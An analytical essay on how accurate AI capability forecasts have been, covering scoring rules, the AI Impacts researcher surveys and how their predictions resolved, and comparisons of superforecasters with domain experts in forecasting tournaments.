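# Should AI Safety Researchers Trust Their Own Forecasts of AI Capability Progress?

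## What is being forecast, by whom, and how accuracy is scored

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will be able to do it. Forecasters use surveys, prediction markets, models of growth in computing power, and extrapolation from past test results. People who work on the risks of advanced AI decide what to study, fund and lobby for partly based on when they expect AI to match or pass human ability. They call a person's probability distribution over that date "timelines". Timelines are short if most of the probability falls in the next few years and long if it is spread over decades.

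A safety researcher might have to choose between a detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques, which could be useful within a year, and a program to recruit and train students, which might take ten years to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The plan looks most valuable in the 2027 world, while the student outreach looks much less valuable there than in the other two. However, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that slow work can still be useful on short timelines, because AI systems could take over research that humans have started. The researcher still needs to estimate how likely each world is, and in practice that estimate comes largely from colleagues.

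Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

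### Three kinds of forecast

The easiest forecasts to check concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems get a score. The forecaster predicts a score for a given date. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts of time horizons work the same way. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 80%. Anyone can check these forecasts within a year or two, but a score is only an indirect measure of what the researcher cares about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, also note that leading benchmarks often saturate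 within two years of release, and once every model scores near the top there is little left to predict.

A milestone forecast predicts when a named achievement will happen. Some milestones are clear, such as the first solution by AI of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems with a $1 million reward each. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected something of that order around 2054, and that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Other milestones are harder to judge, such as the "Automated Coder" forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group within the safety community. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than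 give up AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have to guess when the condition holds. The largest survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), has a milder version of this problem because it counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to.

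Forecasts of distant dates can also be proved too slow sooner than they can be proved too fast. If a capability forecast for 2054 arrives in 2026, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show before 2054 that it was too fast. A tally of such forecasts settled so far will therefore lean towards "too slow", whatever the forecasters' real bias.

Much of safety strategy depends on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and nobody can yet measure how accurate a forecast of 2035 or 2050 is. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Only the earliest part of such a forecast can be checked soon. In aggregate, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 passes without this happening, that will be only weak evidence against the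 forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### Different events under one name

"Human-level AI" is a vague term. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be close. But the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although both questions told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

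The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is on sale, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Its headline date of 2050 is the median forecast on the assumption that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely. Someone who held both medians would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would put even odds on a date some years later.

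In December 2026, the crowd estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was 15 April 2030. A copy of the question on another site, Manifold, lists the criteria, which require a single software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to tell it from a person. A system could pass that test without being good at accounting.

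Interviews show even wider differences. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes two researchers who answered a question about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, however it behaves. Nils Nilsson took it to mean one that could do about 80% of human jobs. People also differ on what it means to "predict" a year for an event. Some mean the year when it becomes more likely than not, and others the year when it becomes almost certain. Some people are also forecasting the effects of AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

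### Who makes the forecasts

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, and call them "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Superforecasters, by contrast, earned the label through accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and many know no more about machine learning than other well-read people. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that superforecasters' accuracy persists over several years, also on geopolitical questions.

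Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than their forecasting record. Those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so not all of them are AI researchers. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have products and shares to sell. Studies include members of the general public mainly as a baseline, to test whether expertise improves forecasts.

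The safety community includes people who work on or closely follow the risks of advanced AI, such as researchers, forecasters, funders and some laboratory staff. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, remarks that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to persuade the rationalists and effective altruists who are most involved in AI safety. Because these groups act on their predictions, their errors are more harmful.

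These groups overlap, so when two of them agree, some of the same people may be in both. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, later scored several groups' forecasts, and also made forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A safety researcher at a large lab with a recent conference paper could belong to three groups at once.

### Scoring a forecast

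Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. If new models break a fifth of benchmark records in a typical month, someone who gives every record a 20% chance of being broken is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will be.

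Scoring rules also give credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better.

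Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance and forecaster B gives it 30%.

| | A (10%) | B (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it happens | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Brier score if it does not happen | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it does not happen | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The event happens, and B scores better on both measures, even though B also thought it unlikely. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If A had said 0.1%, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.998, just under its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty would have tripled to 6.91. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, so it suits questions where the serious mistake is to give a rare event almost no chance.

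Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *q* and states *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest at *p* = *q*. That minimum is *q*(1 − *q*), which is above zero unless the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster who correctly assigns 30% to each event still averages 0.21, so scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions.

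*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives scores of 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the general public on one set of questions from ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting skill. A forecaster who put about 67% on the right answer every time would earn the first score, and one who put about 62% on it would earn the second. Both scores use the group's median forecast for each question, which cancels some individual error.

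The single event in the example favors B over A by 3 to 1, because B gave it three times the probability that A did. Each time the two disagree in the same way and nothing happens, the evidence moves back towards A by 9 to 7, so the fifth such non-event would put A ahead. Even if B's probabilities were exactly right, it would take about 84 independent questions of this sort before B's expected lead in Brier score reached twice its standard error. Real contests have the same problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of bots by 0.26 points a question, but this margin is so small compared with the variation between questions that it gives no real evidence of which team was better.

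Questions about AI are also correlated, because math scores, coding scores and AI companies' revenue all tend to rise when the same models improve. Todd attributes much of the slowness in his early forecasts to one misjudgment. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would continue, and he often put his numbers halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Counting each resulting miss as a separate failure would overstate the evidence. As a rough rule, *n* questions whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 20 questions and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9, and adding more questions at the same correlation would never raise it above 2.

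Many AI forecasts are ranges. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast ranges, so 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. A forecaster can reach any coverage by making the ranges wide enough, so their width matters too.

Signed error records whether a forecast was too fast or too slow. It may be the most useful measure for planning, because a researcher who knows that a group usually predicts progress too late can correct for it. The size of a miss depends on the unit. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He was off by 62 percentage points, or by a little over three years. Benchmark scores often climb steeply through the middle of their range, so a modest error in timing there becomes a large error in points.

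### What it means to trust a forecast

A researcher with two projects has to choose one whether or not anybody forecasts well, so trusting a forecast means giving it weight relative to the alternatives. Suppose colleagues put 60% on fully automated AI research by 2030 and superforecasters put 20%. A researcher who gives the colleagues a weight of 0.7 and the superforecasters 0.3 ends up at 48%. The 0.7 is how much the researcher trusts the colleagues on this question. That weight can be high for benchmark scores and low for the date of human-level AI. A poor record does not by itself lower it, because colleagues who missed by two years still deserve most of the weight if everyone else missed by five.

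Instead of relying on their own forecasts, researchers could use those of other groups, which now include AI forecasters. Alexander reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but, like human superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress year after year. Researchers could also extrapolate a simple trend line, which is a demanding benchmark to beat. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with strong records on AI capabilities got much of their edge just by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. If that's right, much of their success came from a trend that researchers could extrapolate themselves, though believing it still took judgment. Finally, researchers could admit they don't know, spread the probability over a wide range of dates, and favor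 work that holds up across most of them.

A forecaster's measured skill depends on the alternative forecast they are compared with. A common measure is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the alternative's. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.111 gives a skill of 0.56 against someone who always says 50%, but only 0.23 against the public, whose score was 0.145. Nobody yet has a score for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Deciding how much weight to give those forecasts therefore requires indirect evidence, starting with how the same people did on questions that have already been settled.

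## What surveys of AI researchers predicted and how they turned out

The longest record of what AI researchers expect is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research group ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions barely changed between rounds, so readers can see how opinion moved and whether the early forecasts came true.

### How thousands of answers become one date

In 2016 and 2022 the group invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers that year, offered payment, and gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk wouldn't affect whether they replied. About 15% took part. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21% for 2016 and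 17% for 2022. These rates are fairly normal for a survey of this kind, though people who reply may still differ from people who don't.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions. In 2023 each person was asked about four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, so each task got about 250 answers. A random half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task. The other half were given three years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that AI could do the task by each one.

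Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three points for the probability that AI could do the task by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters, so the curve usually passes near the three points rather than through them. Every gamma curve eventually rises toward 100%, so someone who thinks AI may never do a task is treated as expecting it to do so very late. To combine the curves, they averaged the probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

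Pooling people's curves can give a very different date from averaging their dates. Suppose one respondent's 50% date is 10 years away and another's is 100 years away, and both have the simplest gamma curve, in which AI has the same chance of succeeding each year until it does. Their dates average 55 years. The pooled curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, which is neither person's 50% date, because the first person's curve is then at roughly 84% and the second's at 16%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the pooling depend on judgment calls, so the headline date partly reflects the analysts' choices.

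### How wording moves the dates

The survey has two kinds of question about human-level AI, one about tasks (HLMI) and one about occupations. Grace et al. and Alexander give the following dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
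| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between answers to the two questions is huge in every round. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people who got each one don't explain it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, then name a job that would be among the last automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

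The curve fitting also adds some uncertainty here. The year 2116 was 93 years away, but people in the fixed-years half usually didn't give probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, so their curves beyond that point are extrapolated using the gamma distribution.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Some smaller tasks showed the same pattern in 2016. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the example of AI writing a top-40 hit. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 10 years, but those asked for the chance within 10 years said 27.5%. Across the ten tasks Levermore checked, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five,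 the same forecast for three, and earlier forecasts for two.

Alexander thinks many of the researchers had no settled view about when AI would reach human level, which would explain why these changes in wording affected their answers. In his account, they had built a vision program or helped a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they came up with an answer on the spot. A larger sample averages out individual quirks, but the wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. That bias remains even with 2,778 respondents.

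It's also possible that researchers have firm views but think of "tasks" and "occupations" as different things, perhaps because an occupation sounds more physical. This explanation is more charitable to the researchers, but it wouldn't help planners much, because 2047 would then mean something other than what most readers take it to mean. Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions into one forecast, which at least stops analysts from choosing the wording that gives the date they prefer.

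Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because each round used the same wordings. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have reacted to them. The shift is good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but much weaker evidence for the 2047 date, because asking for years instead of probabilities changed the answer by 17 years, more than the shift itself.

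### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Levermore scored the 2016 answers on 32 tasks, using the median response from people who were given fixed probabilities. The survey counts a task as feasible if a top lab could build the system in under a year, so he reasoned that any task feasible 5.5 years after the survey should have been publicly achieved within another year, by February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 had been achieved, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine.

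The researchers' Brier score was 0.19. To test whether they had the speed of progress right, Levermore rescored their forecasts with different dates. The score worsened to 0.27 when he made every date 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.26 when he made every date 1.5 times closer. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest.

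These comparisons probably make the researchers look better than they were. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have scored 0.215. Choosing 31% requires knowing in advance how many tasks AI would complete, but using 29%, the average probability implied by the researchers' forecasts, gives almost exactly the same score. Compared with this constant forecast, the researchers' skill is only about 12%. They were nearly right about how many tasks AI would complete, but their attempts to predict which ones improved their score only a little.

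Some of that comes from the scoring. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance in 3 years and a 50% chance in 10, Levermore counted it as 10% at 5.5 years instead of estimating something in between. He thinks his shortcuts made the score 5–10% worse, and correcting for this would raise the skill to between 16% and 20%. The rounding also exaggerates the effect of moving the dates. A task with a 50% date five years away drops to 10% if that date moves to six years, which may be part of why the score went from 0.19 to 0.25 when Levermore made every date 1.2 times as far away. He also shuffled the dates only once, so 0.31 could be an unlucky draw.

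Levermore also cautions that his judgments about which tasks AI had done were somewhat subjective, and that labs may have had systems they hadn't disclosed. He doubts that accuracy over five years is good evidence of accuracy over several decades, which users of the HLMI date need.

Alexander graded the same 32 forecasts and concluded that the researchers had got the pace "just right". By his count, they were too early on six tasks and too late on six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They were sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. They also predicted that AI would write good high school history essays in 2023, which is when he says it did. But the even split depends on some judgments that could have gone either way. He counted transcribing accented speech as well as a human and reconstructing a 3D scene from video among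 the six tasks that AI did sooner than predicted, but when he later graded the 2022 forecasts, he marked both as not yet done.

### Late dates for things AI could already do

The 2022 survey repeated the same tasks with the same wording, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had completed nine of the tasks, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight of the nine were outside the researchers' 90% range, which means they had given AI less than a 10% chance of doing the task so soon.

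None of the nine completed tasks could have been late, because Alexander was writing before any of the 2022 panel's median dates had passed. The number of successes is more informative than their timing. If the panel had given each of the 32 tasks a 10% chance of being completed by then, about three successes would have been expected, and there were nine. The successes weren't independent, though, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five.

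AI could already do some of the tasks when the survey went out. In 2019 a program named Pluribus beat top poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 panel expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027. AI learned to write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2021, but the panel expected this in 2025. A charitable explanation is that respondents took the questions to mean something harder, because they assumed nobody would ask about something that had already happened.

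Alexander tests this with the five tasks that ChatGPT completed. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, but the panel's median forecasts for these tasks were between four and ten years. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to complete the survey's tasks and the actual order. The panel expected AI to master Angry Birds first, which it still hadn't done.

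One panel forecast well and the next badly, which is strange because both came from the same conferences and answered the same questions. Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, an old joke that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. In his account, "six years" feels like a reasonable answer for a moderately hard task whatever year it is. For something that happened in 2022, that answer was right if given in 2016 but six years too late if given in 2022.

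The data partly support him. If researchers had given the same number of years in 2022 as in 2016, their dates would have moved six years later. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between that and no change. This makes the 2016 success less impressive, since some of it may have come from a habit that happened to suit those years.

Grace and colleagues report that the predicted dates for the same 32 tasks moved an average of one year earlier between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release, although 11 of them moved later. This suggests that researchers can update their forecasts when progress is obvious, but in 2022 they were slow to account for progress that had already happened.

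### The forecasts for open math problems

The surveyed researchers thought math would be among the last things AI would master. In 2016, their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top math journal was 2066. In 2022, the median answer to the same question was 2037, 29 years earlier. In 2023, the pooled forecast was 22 years away, or about 2045. The pooled forecast that year for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, or about 2050.

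The 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, followed another year of rapid progress, but the predicted date for open problems didn't get any closer. Todd reports a median of 2054, about 30 years after the survey, which fits Platt's Law. The 2023 and 2024 dates may not be exactly comparable, because the first comes from a pooled curve and the second is a median.

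By November 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of open problems. That month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers had expected this to take about 30 years, and it took about two. The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly larger, because a lab has to be able to build such a system before the system can produce a result.

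A single early event doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 30 years still gives it about a 4.5% chance of happening within two, assuming the simplest gamma curve. But the math forecast missed in the same direction as the forecasts for the nine tasks from 2022, and by much more.

Other forecasters also expected a longer wait. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of experts, a quarter gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. In June 2026, the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The Metaculus question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal,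 so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable.

The researchers may have gone wrong by judging how hard a task would be for AI from how hard it is for people. Alexander notes that both panels put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and hard-sounding ones about 50 years away. Open math problems, which defeat nearly everyone, got some of the latest dates, while the 2016 panel expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans within six years. When Alexander wrote, AI could write essays but still couldn't fold laundry that well.

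### What working on AI teaches about its pace

AI researchers' forecasts show the least sign of skill in judging which tasks AI will manage next, even though the researchers know a great deal about what current systems get wrong and why, which should help most with this question. Their ordering of the tasks was only slightly useful in 2016 and close to useless in 2022. One reason may be that the survey questions treat each task as a separate problem, as if a different team would have to solve each one. Much AI research did work that way in 2016, but by late 2022 one general language model could complete five of the tasks, and expertise in any one of them wouldn't have helped much to predict that.

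Researchers might still be good at forecasting their own subfield, but nobody seems to have tested this. Levermore and Alexander both scored the panel's median answer, which doesn't show whether people who work on computer vision did better on the vision tasks. A test should be possible, because the 2023 survey included a question about which area of AI respondents had worked in longest, and the team assigned the tasks at random. Someone could compare each specialist group with everybody else on the same tasks as the forecast dates arrive.

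For now there is only indirect evidence. Most respondents in 2023 thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. Noticing a speedup is useful, but it's easier than predicting one, and the typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years.

The researchers' forecasts about their own work were cautious. They predicted that AI would be able to replicate a high-quality machine learning paper in 12 years and to research and write one in 19. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). They may know about difficulties that outsiders miss, or they may overestimate the difficulty of their work because every job looks complicated to the people who do it. The math forecasts show that a reputation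 for difficulty can badly mislead forecasters. It will take years to find out which explanation is right for AI research.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they're highly reliable. She argues for collecting them anyway because policy always rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That seems right. Todd scored more recent forecasts and also found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they did better than superforecasters.

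A safety researcher who uses these surveys should probably assume that the dates are too late, since the errors since 2022 have mostly gone that way. But the dates shouldn't all be moved earlier by the same amount. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 panel expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. A project that depends on when AI can write code or prove theorems needs much earlier dates, while one that depends on robots may need no change, or later dates.

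## How superforecasters and domain experts did on the same questions

Since 2021, several projects have put the same questions to AI specialists and to skilled forecasters from outside the field. Comparing their answers helps test whether expertise improves forecasts. The surveys of AI researchers can't show this, because nobody else answered the questions. Experts usually expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did, but both groups usually underestimated it.

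### The first benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned generalist forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, which has free-response problems from high school math contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

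Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, gives the results for the first year. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it rose to 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

Hypermind's software may have caused part of the MMLU miss. A participant commenting on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, said the interface limited how wide a forecast could be. The participant thought a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but almost certainly not the MATH result.

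Expertise didn't help at first. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters had, and he believed most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still. In mid-2022, after seeing how wrong everyone had been, he registered his own forecasts for the following year. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt first, then AI experts, then superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last.

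*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress. Correcting for that in 2021 would have made forecasts for the next two years less accurate, because they were already too slow.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

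The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader comparison from June to October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Only 32 of the original 80 experts specialized in AI, so the experts' AI forecasts may come from fewer than 20 specialists.

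By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth is a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

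| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These seem to be the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, an unbiased group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off.

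The experts assigned each actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, this would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but improvements in the same language models contributed to all four results. With an average correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, which reduces the ratio to roughly 5 to 1. This is decent but far from conclusive evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

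Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. Before the tournament, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) had distinguished three claims: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. The tournament supports only the first. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

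Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. A safety researcher would probably gain more by asking several people than by choosing carefully between experts and superforecasters. But a median only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If everyone wrongly expects AI to slow down, the median forecast will be wrong too, and even the tournament's medians didn't clearly beat the trend line.

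### Why expecting little change failed for AI

Superforecasters have a real skill, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* indicates that AI systems now have it too. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar events have happened, and then adjust for the details of the case. In geopolitics this tends to mean expecting little change, because in any given year most governments don't fall and most feared wars don't start. But AI had never won gold at the Olympiad, so a simple count of past cases gave a base rate of zero.

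The same habit leads forecasters to underestimate anything that grows exponentially. Suppose AI's time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months. A year ago it was 15 minutes, so it has gained 45 minutes since then. A forecaster who expects the same gain each year predicts a time horizon of 2.5 hours in two years. If the doubling continues, it will be 16 hours.

This forecaster could still start from "no change" and get the right answer by applying it to the *growth rate*. The problem is therefore choosing the base rate, which is harder than it looks in hindsight. Exponential trends do end, and someone who had seen many of them flatten might reasonably expect a slowdown. Because AI's trend has continued so far, that person would have kept underestimating progress.

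Forecasts from the tournament provide direct evidence that participants expected the growth to slow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their assumptions with those of the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Over eight years, spending would roughly double at the superforecasters' rates and grow 10- to 180-fold at Epoch AI's. Superforecasters also expected slower improvement in algorithms.

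The experts' forecasts of spending growth, at 6–20% a year, were nearly as far from Epoch AI's figure as the superforecasters' were, so foreseeing how much companies would spend doesn't explain why the experts did better on benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. A reader who checked the tournament's report commented that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by less. The reader thought even the experts' first figures were too low, so at least on this question, talking to superforecasters seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse.

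Following the trend can also fail, as it would have for the MATH benchmark in 2021. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced the benchmark that year, found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. The Hypermind forecasters' figure of 13% implied that the best model's odds of solving a problem would double in a year, but the odds rose about 13-fold.

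### Where caution did better

The tournament's climate questions went the other way. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

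The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Only nine climate experts entered the tournament, so this is weak evidence about climate experts in general. Still, experts may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and AI may happen to be the field where high expectations were more accurate. That would weaken the case for deferring to experts on AI.

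Enthusiasm for their subject doesn't explain the whole AI result, though, because the AI experts still weren't optimistic enough. They gave the four results an average chance of only 24.6%. It seems more plausible that experts in both fields paid attention to reasons for rapid change, and that software improved without the costs and construction delays that held back hydrogen plants and carbon capture. If so, superforecasters' caution should be more useful for questions about factories, power supplies or adoption than for questions about test scores.

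Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had any.

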